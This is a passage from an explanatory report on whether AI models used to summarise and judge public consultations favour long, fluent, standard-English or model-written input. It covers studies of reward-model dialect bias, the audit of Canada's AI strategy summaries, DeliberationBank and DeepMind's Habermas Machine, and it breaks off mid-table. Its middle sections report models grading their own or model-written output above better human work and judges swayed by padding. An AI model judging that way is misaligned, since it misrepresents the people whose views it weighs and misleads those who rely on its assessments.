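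These results come from 2024, and later models may treat hedges differently. The graders were supposed to reward correct answers, so they were wrong to mark down a correct answer for sounding hesitant. In a consultation, however, a good synthesis would report a resident's hesitation as tentative support, and leaving that resident out would be unfair.

Dialect is easier to separate from content because researchers can compare versions of the same text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. These models grade text in general and do not consider a particular person's opinion. The models' choices matched people's preferences 4% less often on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English. They also often scored the African American Language version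 of a text lower.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that dialect affects newer models too. All four model families tested, including GPT-5.5, gave worse answers to reasoning problems written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than to the same problems in standard American English. An embedding model still placed AAVE tweets close in meaning to versions that people had rewritten in standard English. The average cosine similarity between versions was 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts.

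One possible cause of the accuracy gap is that AAVE text has slightly more tokens per word, tokens being the short units into which software splits a model's input. Elle removed this difference by feeding nine models text one character at a time. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, which suggests that most of it comes from what the models learned in training.

Elle's tests of reward models gave less consistent results. The models scored isolated words found only in AAVE above those found only in standard English, but they penalised AAVE in full passages of reasoning, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. These results do not show that every model marks down every comment in dialect. Lower accuracy on AAVE was the more consistent finding, and it suggests a different risk, that a synthesizer may misread what some contributors want.

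### Models prefer text that models wrote

If Anna asked a chatbot to turn her three points into 300 polished words, she might benefit from models' preference for text written by models.

In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. Every pair appeared in both orders. For products, each model chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. Across all combinations of writer and judge, models picked the model-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

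Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed these choices to test whether each model especially favoured its own writing. After accounting for how much the judges as a whole favoured each writer's text, and how much each judge favoured model-written text in general, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so there may be no such preference. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points or more. On this evidence, Anna's chatbot could give her an advantage even if it were a different model from the council's synthesizer.

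Other studies do report that models favour their own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared models' scores for their own answers with more reliable reference judgements and found that the scores were often too high, though less so for larger models. However, Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style removed a third to a half of the preference, so much of it seems to come from style.

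The most recent evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so the problem persists in some of the strongest models available in late 2026. Because the alternative came from a person, it is unclear whether the models recognised their own work or just liked how models write. The human work also differed in substance, so it is unclear how much of the preference was about style. In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart that a human designer kept clean and simple. A model that judges by similar standards might prefer the cluttered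 version.

### Why models might favour such text

One proposed explanation is that longer texts simply give a model more to attend to. Before producing each word, a model gives every earlier token a score $s$ for relevance, and uses the scores to decide how much of its attention each token gets. The share that goes to person $i$'s contribution is

$$\text{share}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in c_i} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}$$

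where the bottom sum covers all the tokens in the prompt. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token and the prompt contains only the five Mill Road comments. If every word had the same score, Anna would get 300/327, or 92%, of the attention. For Dev's three words to get as much attention as Anna's 300, each of them would need a score higher by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. A model can learn to score some words far above others, so Anna's advantage is only a starting point that training can remove. Real models also make many such calculations in parallel, and attending to a sentence doesn't mean agreeing with it.

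This explanation predicts the steady decline in the Qwen models' accuracy as the wrong argument grew longer. But all five of Soumik's judges presumably use attention, and two of them did not reward an answer nearly three times as long. More tokens may contribute to a preference for length, but they do not always produce one.

There is better evidence that models respond to the number of distinct claims. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2024 analysis which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests this more directly with models that judge answers to questions about images. In one set of answer pairs, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers changed the mix so that the more informative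 answer was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the first set and 50% on the second, close to the judges' actual scores.

This could also explain much of the results of Ko and colleagues' length test, because a peer that invents evidence can fit more of it into three paragraphs. If so, the results would be less worrying for honest consultations, since someone who gives more genuine reasons may deserve more space. Padding would then help only if the model mistook it for more reasons, as three of Soumik's judges may have done.

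A third explanation is that models learn these preferences from people. Developers ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer long, polished answers, the language model may learn to prefer them too. Soumik's two annotators leaned slightly towards markdown, and training could have amplified such a preference. However, people in Laurito's experiment usually rejected GPT-4's product descriptions, which every model preferred. *Beyond the Surface* also found self-preference in models that had not had this training. Human ratings may therefore strengthen some of these biases, but they can't explain all of them.

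Familiarity may be a better explanation for the preference for model-written text. A model's perplexity on a text measures how badly it predicts the words, so ordinary, fluent prose has low perplexity. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. This would help explain why models share the preference, because models trained on similar data should find one another's prose easy to predict. Familiarity also fits some of the results on dialect, such as Elle's finding that in 93% of pairs, models were less certain about what would come next in the AAVE version of a text than in the standard version. But it does not fit the higher scores that reward models gave to isolated AAVE words.

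### How far this applies to people's opinions

Most of these experiments forced a model to choose one answer, while a synthesizer can report several views together. A small preference for Anna's comment might only move her plan from the third sentence to the second. A synthesizer also has no correct answer to check against. When Qwen rejected a long wrong argument, it could check the passage, but nothing in the five comments can show that Anna is wrong to want 20 in school hours only. This might make a synthesizer easier to sway, or it might report each view without taking sides. The budget discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran also had no right answers, and those who wrote more had more influence, though not necessarily because of their style.

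Following the majority is a mistake in Ko and colleagues' experiment, but it is often what a synthesizer should do. When all five peers gave the same wrong answer, the larger Qwen model was right on only 7% of the open gender questions, compared with 99% when it answered alone. On the settled questions, a second wrong peer also swayed it more than three paragraphs from one peer did. A model this sensitive to how many people hold a view would probably respond to the fact that three residents want 20 all day. Length may therefore matter most when opinion is evenly split, or when views held by one person each are competing for a mention.

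The effect of a model's own views could also be mistaken for a bias about style. Żatuchin discusses an experiment in which models answering a question favoured passages they had generated themselves over passages from a search, but the generated passages also restated the models' existing views. If a synthesizer's own views supported part-time speed limits, it might give Anna's plan more space however she wrote it. A rewriting test avoids this problem because her stance stays the same in every version.

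Many of the models in these experiments, including Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also several generations behind the best models of December 2026. Some biases fade in newer models. Presentation order had a large effect on some judges in Laurito's experiment, whereas Soumik found almost no effect. But dialect gaps remained in GPT-5.5, and the models in Epoch's November tests still preferred their own work. Ko and colleagues also tried a reasoning model, o4-mini, as the decider, and it too followed its peers once most of them were wrong. They did not test it with longer arguments.

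The results on judges apply most directly to consultation tools that grade contributions before summarising them. The software that Cosla maintains, for example, ranks quotations by their scores. Soumik gave judges a similar task, so a judge that gives higher scores to padding or bullet points could rank Ben's and Dev's comments lower before anyone writes a synthesis.

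## Whose submissions go missing from summaries of real public input, and is writing style the reason?

In two large studies that compared summaries with opinions real people wrote, the summaries matched unusual views less closely than common ones. In Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, they also matched very short responses less closely than longer ones. Neither study varied writing style while keeping the content fixed, so they are better evidence about whose views were missing than about why they were missing.

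### Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025, Canada's ministry for innovation and industry (ISED) asked the public 26 questions about AI policy. More than 11,300 people gave over 64,600 responses in 30 days, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Four language models sorted the responses into themes. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that staff reviewed the sorting at several stages, and that ISED wanted at least 90% of responses in the right category.

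Mahajan audited the published six-sentence summaries of two topics, education and public trust. The audit covers 2,496 records on education and 2,757 on trust. These 5,253 records come from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom wrote about both topics. The coverage scores work as described earlier, and the threshold for exclusion is again one standard deviation below the average.

The audit left out some of the people a summary is most likely to overlook. Mahajan removed responses of fewer than five words, so Dev's "Yes to 20" would have been excluded. Mahajan also removed responses in French, 71 on education and 83 on trust, so the results can't show whether the summaries covered French speakers as well as they covered English speakers.

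### Were the summaries worse than random text?

In the April 2026 version of the paper, Mahajan reported that both official summaries did worse than chance. The chance baseline came from picking six responses at random, treating them as a six-sentence summary, scoring everyone against it, and repeating this 2,000 times. The official summaries' average coverage was 9.1% lower than this baseline on education and 8.0% lower on trust.

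This comparison was unfair to the official summaries because a whole response can be much longer than one sentence. On Mill Road, it would be like comparing one sentence written by the council with Anna's entire 300-word comment. Her comment makes more points, and she wrote it as a resident answering the same question as her neighbours, so it could easily be closer to the average comment without being a better summary.

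Mahajan later changed the baseline to random text of exactly the same length as the summaries. According to that version's abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, the official summaries had higher average coverage than the random text. This reverses the April result, although the difference was statistically significant with only some embedding models. There is no longer good reason to believe that Canada's summaries were worse than random text, but the evidence that they were better isn't firm either.

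In a harder test in the later version, software selected passages from some submissions, up to the length of the official summary, and Mahajan measured how well those passages covered other submissions not used in the selection. The passages had higher average coverage than the official summaries and also did better for the people with the lowest scores, so the summaries could have covered people better without being longer. But the software selected passages to raise the same kind of score that Mahajan measured, whereas officials also had to write something readable.

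### Critics of AI had the lowest coverage

In the April version, Mahajan sorted responses with similar embeddings into nine groups for education and seven for trust. On education, the group that criticised educational technology fared worst, with 78.6% falling below the exclusion threshold, compared with 16.9% of all respondents. On trust, the group that distrusted oversight fared worst, with 88.1% below the threshold, compared with 15.3% overall. The later abstract also reports low coverage of criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight.

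The 88.1% figure probably exaggerates how much the trust summary left out. The summary's last sentence mentions both strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation. A submission saying that no regulator could ever make AI safe might score poorly against that sentence, but an official who read the summary would still learn that some people distrusted AI.

The gap on education is easier to believe. That summary mentions job losses and dependence on AI for thinking. But Mahajan used GPT-4o-mini to check how the summary handled disagreements between groups, and according to that check, it gave the case for workforce skills and left out the opposing criticism of educational technology.

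GPT-4o-mini also classified four of the six education sentences as softer than what the closest respondents had written, and a fifth as a reversal. The fifth sentence reports an emphasis on critical thinking over narrow technical training, while the closest respondents wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training focused on AI. This looks more like a weakened version of their demand than a reversal of it. A simple count of mentions would miss that a blunt opinion can appear in a summary but lose most of its force.

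Mahajan's argument based on key phrases is weaker. About 77% of the education summary's key phrases came from respondents, but only 13% of respondents' key phrases appeared in the summary. The figures for trust were 83% and 18%. Mahajan calls this pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression, but any short, accurate summary would show it. Each summary supplied 30 key phrases and respondents supplied more than 2,200, so even a summary made entirely of respondents' phrases could repeat little more than 1% of them. The reported percentages are higher because the software matched word stems.

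### Did brevity and tone make a difference?

The April version also estimates how features of a person's writing affected their coverage. The aim was to compare short responses with longer ones that were otherwise alike. Let $T_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is among the shortest fifth and 0 if it isn't, $Y_i$ its coverage score, and $X_i$ its other measured features. The estimated effect of being short is

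$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \frac{T_i\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_1(X_i))}{\hat\pi(X_i)} - \frac{(1-T_i)\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_0(X_i))}{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}\right]$$

Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are a statistical model's predicted scores for a response with those features if it is short and if it is not, and $\hat\pi$ is the estimated probability that such a response is short. The first two terms give the predicted effect of brevity. The other two correct that prediction using the model's errors, with more weight on responses that are unusual for their group, such as a short response that otherwise resembles the long ones. Mahajan used the same method for the other features in the table.

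| Feature of the response | Effect on coverage, education | Effect on coverage, trust |
|---|---|---|
| Among the shortest fifth | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| More assertive words than the median | +0.023 | +0.025 |
| More hedging words than the median | +0.003 | +0.014 |
| Among the 40% furthest from the centre of their group | −0.010 | −0.006 |

On education, the standard deviation of coverage scores was about 0.12. Being among the shortest fifth of responses lowered a response's score by about a third of a standard deviation, and assertive wording raised it by about a fifth of one. If scores followed a bell curve, a drop of a third of a standard deviation would raise the share of people below Mahajan's threshold from 16% to about 25%.

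That is a noticeable disadvantage, but it can't explain most of the critics' poor coverage. More than half of the people in each of the two worst-covered groups fell below the threshold, so the typical member scored more than one standard deviation below average. On education, brevity would account for only about a third of that gap even if every critic had written a very short response.

The result for assertive wording may have little to do with confidence. Mahajan's software looked for words such as "must", "requires", "essential" and "critical", which are common in policy documents. The education summary also mentions critical thinking. Unless the software ignored that phrase, a response that praised critical thinking would have counted as more assertive and also matched the summary because of its content.

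Hedged responses, which contain words such as "might" and "I think", also had slightly higher coverage. If confident and hesitant wording both go with higher coverage, the degree of confidence probably doesn't matter. Both may be more common in responses that develop an argument.

How unusual a response was seems to have mattered more than its length. In a separate regression, a response one standard deviation further from the centre of its group scored 0.083 lower on education and 0.070 lower on trust, while one standard deviation of extra length raised the score by only about 0.025. Part of the effect of unusual content may come from the method, because Mahajan used the same embeddings to measure how unusual a response was and how well the summary covered it.

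The regression is also hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. If each standard deviation of distance lowers the score by 0.083, the furthest 40% of responses should score roughly 0.13 lower than the rest on education, yet the table gives 0.010. A likely reason is that Mahajan's control variables include distance itself, so the table would show only the difference left after adjusting for distance.

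The same list includes word count, which raises a doubt about the brevity estimate. Responses in the shortest fifth always have fewer words than the rest, so an analysis that adjusts for word count has no real matches to compare. The regression suggests that longer responses scored somewhat higher, but the exact figures for brevity are not very reliable.

### Other reasons why short responses might score low

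Length can change an embedding score even when the summary treats everyone alike. In Liu and Shu's test, the shift with one embedding model was about four times Mahajan's estimate of 0.04 for brevity.

This would be easy to check because the Canadian responses are public. A researcher could shorten some long responses without dropping any of their points, then score both versions against the same published summary. Any difference in score would come from the measure, since the summary wouldn't change. Mahajan repeated the audit with two other embedding models and found that the same groups fared worst, but that doesn't show whether the effect of brevity is real.

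Short responses may also have contained fewer points. Each record combined a person's answers to up to three questions, so someone who answered only one would tend to have a shorter record, with less for the six summary sentences to match.

Mahajan adjusted only for features of the text, and acknowledges that education, policy expertise and first language could affect both how people write and how well a summary covers them. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, notes that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The respondents were also far from a cross-section of the country. ISED lists IT, technology and cybersecurity as the largest sector, at 35%. An executive at a software company might write at length, use words like "essential", and want Canada to adopt AI faster. The summary could match that response well because many others wanted the same thing.

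People whose views were poorly represented on one topic were often poorly represented on the other. Of the 2,392 people who wrote about both, 154 fell below the threshold twice, compared with about 54 if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan takes this as a sign that exclusion depends partly on the person's writing style and not only on the topic. But people's opinions could also explain the overlap, since somebody who wants AI kept out of schools may well doubt that a regulator can make it safe. Style was not especially consistent either, as only 62% of people used the same register on both topics.

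The abstract of the later version doesn't mention brevity, assertiveness or hedging, so it's unclear whether the style effects still held after the revision that reversed the comparison with random text. For now, these effects are better treated as a reason to run a rewriting test than as evidence that style changed Canada's summaries.

### Language models or officials?

Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way neural networks summarise varied public input. But the audit compares the responses with a published report that both models and civil servants shaped. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes ISED as saying that human reviewers "validated and refined" the AI analyses. ISED also said that it paraphrased some of the models' output in the report and used some of it directly. Readers can't tell which sentences came from the models and which came from civil servants.

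The critics' views could have been lost at any of several steps. The models sorted responses into a fixed set of themes, and a response that rejected the whole idea of an AI strategy may not have fitted any of them. Even at 90% accuracy, about 6,500 of the 64,600 responses could have been misclassified, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether this happened more often to short or angry responses. Officials preparing a strategy to promote AI may also have found proposals more useful than objections. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) criticised the government for what it left out of its description of the results.

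The audit did not compare the models with human summarisers, which makes it even harder to attribute the omissions to the models. People who analyse consultations by hand often disagree. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that the UK's Consult tool agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams doing the same task agreed with each other 55% of the time. A team that summarised the Canadian responses without AI might have overlooked the same critics, or different people.

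### DeliberationBank and its judge model

DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, is a useful comparison because language models wrote its summaries without help from officials. It contains the 3,000 opinions and 4,500 sets of ratings described earlier. Its ten questions cover subjects such as tariffs, vaccination, tipping and how AI has changed people's lives.

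The researchers gave 18 models between 10 and 300 opinions at a time and had each model write three summaries for every combination of question and input size. They wanted to score each summary against every opinion it was based on. That made almost 700,000 pairs, too many for human raters, so they trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how people would rate them.

DeliberationJudge takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would rate the summary for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymakers. The researchers trained it on 3,600 sets of human ratings and tested it on the other 900. Its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested. It took about 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the general-purpose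 models took more than 8 seconds.

The correlation was about 0.50 on representativeness, the dimension that matters most here, so the predictions account for roughly a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the rest is probably noise, because each rating came from one person on one occasion. A judge like this is too unreliable to determine whether a particular summary represents Dev, but it can still detect a difference between large groups as long as its errors aren't biased towards one of them.

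It is less convincing as a way to rank models. Its ranking of five models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, and with five models, a random ordering would do at least that well about one time in six. The 18 models' overall scores were also close together, from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini.

### Two kinds of minority opinion

The researchers tried two ways of identifying minority opinions. For the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked each contributor whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. People who answered yes had lower predicted representativeness with every model the researchers tested. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. DeliberationJudge's scores compress the five-point rating scale into a range of 0.25 to 0.75,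 so these gaps equal about 0.6 and 0.2 points on the original scale.

For the second, they looked for opinions whose embeddings were isolated. They first grouped opinions by stance or subject, and then calculated for each opinion $x$

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{\text{average density of opinions around the neighbours of } x}{\text{density of opinions around } x}$$

A value well above 1 means an opinion has fewer others close to it than its neighbours do. The researchers treated the most isolated tenth of each group as a minority. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower on representativeness than the rest, or about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale. The gap was similar for every model, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040. For random groups of the same size, it was only 0.001.

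The gap isn't due to chance or to one poorly performing model. Whether it is unfair depends on who is left out. One of the isolated opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and another from someone who thinks tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. A short summary of 1,000 opinions would normally omit both, however well written they were.

The two definitions also picked out very different people, with less than 10% overlap. The kombucha brewer did not feel like part of a minority. Many who did feel that way had written ordinary responses. One of them, for example, was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data.

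The researchers suggest that people in the self-identified minority were easier to overlook because they wrote with less confidence or clarity. That would be an effect of style, but they support it with only a few examples. In the tariff example, the person is also unsure about the issue itself, so rewriting the response to sound confident would change its meaning. Undecided people may also give lukewarm ratings to any summary, and DeliberationJudge would learn to predict that. In Canada, hedged responses had slightly higher coverage than others, the opposite of what we would expect if less confident writing were easier to overlook.

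### Headcount

A minority's small size can explain much of the gap without any bias. The Mill Road summary that opens with the common wish for 20 shows each view as having about as much support as it had. Ewa would still probably rate it lower than Ben would, since most of it describes what other people want. If 900 of 1,000 people hold one view, an accurate summary will match the average member of that majority better than the average member of the minority.

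The DeliberationBank researchers attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the small number of minority responses. They didn't check whether the summaries gave those views less weight than their numbers justified. If 100 out of 1,000 people oppose a plan, a summary that mentions "some opposition" gives them low coverage but describes them fairly, while one that reports unanimous agreement wrongly leaves them out.

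### Position in the prompt

The DeliberationBank paper also tested whether models overlook people because of where their opinions appear in the input. The researchers gave GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model the first 500 or all 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on AI, and calculated average representativeness at each place in the list. Scores went up and down along the list with no consistent trend, and the researchers conclude that position is not a major source of bias in their setting. These results, reported in the appendix, don't support the paper's claim that it uncovered order bias, which is the basis for the order effect mentioned earlier.

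In the main experiment, average scores rose as the number of opinions in the list grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

This seems to conflict with the parliamentary study described earlier, in which models tended to leave out speeches in the middle, but both results could be right. DeliberationJudge measures coverage, and with 1,000 opinions on tariffs, a view from the middle of the list will usually have a near-duplicate close to the start or the end. A model could ignore hundreds of opinions in the middle and still write a summary that matches most of them. A parliamentary speech is less likely to have a near-duplicate. If so, position matters most for people whose views nobody else holds, and an average over everyone in a large consultation could hide this effect. The DeliberationBank researchers also looked mainly for a steady rise or fall, and a shallow dip in the middle would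 be harder to spot among the fluctuations.

The order of responses is unlikely to explain the Canadian gaps. Critics of AI would have to have repeatedly appeared in unfavourable positions, and the ministry's models sorted responses into themes, so the original order matters less.

### Distance from the expected answer

Some people answer a different question from the one they were asked. Canada asked for ideas for an AI strategy, but many of the people with the lowest scores rejected AI altogether or disputed the assumptions behind the consultation. Their responses would differ greatly from any summary that stuck to the questions, whether a model or an official wrote it.

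DeliberationBank offers some indirect support for this explanation. When most answers are similar, one summary can come close to nearly everyone's views, and models did better on narrower subjects, such as tipping and real names on social media, where opinions were more concentrated. They did worse on the question about internet influencers, where people raised many different points. Eleven of the 18 models also scored higher on questions with two clear sides than on open-ended ones.

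This explanation fits the Canadian results better than brevity does because it accounts for who fared worst as well as for a small average difference. It doesn't excuse the summary, though, because a minister deciding whether to put AI in schools needs to know that some people want none of it, even if the question was about which skills to teach.

Content and style are also hard to separate here, because people who reject a plan often do so bluntly. Suppose one parent writes "Keep this rubbish away from my kids" and another writes "The strategy should exclude generative AI from primary schools." They want much the same thing, but the second comment sounds like a policy proposal and would fit more easily into a list of themes. If a summary mentioned only the second, a researcher looking at coverage scores would struggle to tell whether the first was left out because of its opinion or its tone.

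### Dialect and language

Neither study tested whether dialect made a difference. Mahajan had no information about respondents' backgrounds, and the DeliberationBank researchers did not break their results down by dialect.

If a synthesizer misread comments in dialect, as the experiments described earlier suggest it might, neither set of results might show the mistakes. If dialect speakers mostly agreed with everyone else, the summary would match their opinions even if the synthesizer had misunderstood all their comments. The misreading would hurt them only when they wanted something different, and the embedding scores might not reveal that either, since the model that calculates them may have trouble with the same text.

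## Does a reward model that predicts each person's vote serve clear writers better?

Neither Canada's summaries nor DeliberationBank's involved a vote. In the candidate-and-vote design, each resident has one vote, so Anna's 300 words should count for no more than Dev's three. But a reward model predicts the votes instead of residents casting them, and it may be more accurate for some people than for others.

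Google DeepMind has built two systems of this kind and tested them with thousands of people. Neither system's paper reports whether people who wrote more, or more clearly, got more of what they wanted. The reasons to expect such an advantage come from how the systems work and from tests of other models.

### Predicting agreement and adding it up

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, put them in 746 small groups, and asked each group questions such as whether to lower the speed limit.

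For each question, people had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model with 70 billion parameters generated 16 candidate statements from all the group's opinions, which were put in a new random order each time. The reward model then used the question, one person's opinion and one candidate to predict a score for how much that person would agree. It did this for every person and candidate, producing 80 scores for a group of five. A formula combined each candidate's five scores into one number, and the group saw the candidate with the highest number. Everyone rated both their agreement with it and its quality from 1 to 7.

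The reward model learned from ratings of earlier statements. Whenever a person had rated one statement more than a point above another, the model was trained to score the first one higher, given only what that person had written. The researchers collected 10,434 such pairs. They excluded about a third of participants for rating the same statements inconsistently when they saw them twice. People who find written English difficult might be more likely to rate inconsistently, which would have left the model with fewer of them to learn from, but the researchers did not examine this.

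The formula that combines the scores is a social welfare function, a rule from economics for turning individual well-being into a single figure for the group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them called isoelastic functions:

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1\\[2ex] \sqrt[n]{u_1u_2\cdots u_n} & \alpha=1\end{cases}$$

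Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s predicted agreement, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight the rule gives to low scores. At $\alpha = 0$, the formula is the ordinary average, or utilitarian rule. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the lowest score matters, which is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares.

Suppose two residents would score one statement 0.9 and a third would score it 0.2, while all three would score another statement 0.6. The utilitarian rule picks the first statement, by 0.67 to 0.60. The Rawlsian rule picks the second, by 0.6 to 0.2, and so does the rule with $\alpha = 1$, by 0.60 to 0.55.

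With real groups, the choice of rule made no reliable difference. The researchers had the system choose statements under all three rules, and each rule's choices did not consistently do best by that rule's own standard. The only clear difference was the opposite of what the rules are meant to produce, with the utilitarian choices pleasing the least satisfied members more than the Rawlsian choices did.

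An example about smoking at home shows how the rules can agree. Four people rated the system's statement 5, 7, 3 and 7, and gave 4, 6, 2 and 4 to a statement from a version without the selection step. The first statement has the higher average, product and minimum, so it would win under every rule. If candidates usually differ in this way, a council that raised $\alpha$ to protect people would see little change.

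The selection step as a whole did help. On questions that divided a group, at least one of the system's statements won everyone's agreement in 41% of rounds with the step and 32% without it. Much of the system's benefit therefore depends on predictions about individuals.

### Leaving people out

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the particular people in the group. For some statements, they secretly left out one or two of the five opinions, then asked all five people to rate the result. The people whose opinions were left out agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on the 7-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), about half the distance from "somewhat agree" to "agree". They rated its quality only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

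This is close to the leave-one-out test described earlier, but it measures agreement instead of the distance between two texts. The gap is good evidence that contributions influence the synthesis, since a system that wrote pleasant statements for anybody would have shown none. But 0.47 is an average over everyone. If being left out lowered agreement by 0.80 points for fluent writers and 0.14 for terse writers, the average for equal numbers of each would also be 0.47. The researchers had the data to compare the two kinds of writer, but they do not report doing so.

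They did see the risk. They could not say exactly why people preferred the system's statements, and thought participants might be using quality as a stand-in for agreement. If so, they warned, "more confident or authoritative users will wield more influence over the consensus". They don't explain how this would happen, but it could happen through training. The model that writes the candidate statements learned from statements that participants had rated as good quality. If those statements tended to echo confident contributors, the model would have learned to do the same.

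Two examples that the researchers picked at random from divided groups show how uneven individual influence can be. In one, the person who wrote the longest of three opinions (48 words) wanted lower speed limits, and a second person wanted lower ones in built-up areas. But the statement began by calling present limits appropriate, which was closest to the shortest opinion (32 words). It mentioned the longest opinion's points about fuel and pollution only as things the public should learn about.

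When the question was whether the government should subsidise house prices, the statement was one new sentence followed by a participant's entire opinion, copied almost word for word. That opinion was the longest of the five, but only by about two words. Another version of the system, given a few examples but no special training, copied the shortest opinion instead and corrected its typos. One person can evidently supply nearly the whole text even when votes count equally, though nothing in these examples suggests that length determined whose opinion was copied.

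### Ranking in place of scoring

The Habermas Machine replaced scores with rankings. The system, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, again writes 16 candidates and predicts how each person would score each one. It then ranks the candidates for each person by predicted score and holds a simulated election using the Schulze method.

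This method compares candidates two at a time. Let $d(X,Y)$ be the number of people who rank $X$ above $Y$. If one candidate beats every other in these head-to-head contests, it wins. Sometimes there is no such candidate because the results go round in a circle. Suppose that among seven people, $X$ beats $Y$ by 5 to 2, $Y$ beats $Z$ by 5 to 2, and $Z$ beats $X$ by 4 to 3. The Schulze method then looks at chains of victories and treats each chain as being as strong as its narrowest win:

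$$p(X,Y)=\max_{\text{chains from } X \text{ to } Y}\ \Big(\min_{\text{wins in the chain}} d\Big)$$

$X$ has a chain to $Z$ through $Y$ with a strength of 5, while $Z$'s win over $X$ has a strength of only 4, so $X$ finishes ahead of $Z$. $X$ also finishes ahead of $Y$, by 5 to 4, and wins the election. This method also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16 candidates.

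In an experiment with 75 groups, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had received some training and could earn a bonus. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected how people rated and ranked statements. People still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length.

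However, that adjustment concerns the length of the group's statement, not of the opinions behind it. The article reports no test of whether longer or clearer opinions had more influence, and no later analysis of the project's public data appears to have tested this.

The closest result is the one mentioned earlier about minority views. The researchers used embeddings to place every opinion and every group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then looked for the weights that best reproduced the statement's position $y$ from the positions $x_i$ of the individual opinions:

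$$y \approx \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The minority's weight is the sum of the weights of everyone on the less popular side. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29. After people wrote critiques and the machine revised its statement, their weight rose to 0.36.

So the machine did not neglect people because they were outnumbered. But a minority of two would have the same total weight even if all of it came from the fluent member and none from the terse one. The positions were also approximate, correlating at 0.64 with participants' own ratings of where they stood. That is enough to compare large groups but not to place each person reliably.

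Even a direct test on this data would provide little evidence about the shortest comments, because both systems required opinions to be between 10 and 200 words long. Opinions for the Habermas Machine averaged 65 words. Of the five Mill Road comments, only Ewa's, at exactly ten words, would have been allowed.

### How one clear writer could outvote two terse ones

Suppose only Anna, Ben and Carla had commented on Mill Road, and the system had to choose between "20 in school hours" and "20 all day". Anna strongly prefers school hours, and Ben and Carla prefer all day just as strongly. The reward model predicts Anna's scores perfectly from her 300-word comment. Ben wrote only "Make it 20, my kids cross there", which fits either plan, and Carla's comment is no more specific, so the model predicts scores near the middle for both of them. The numbers in the table are invented.

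| | School hours, true | All day, true | School hours, predicted | All day, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
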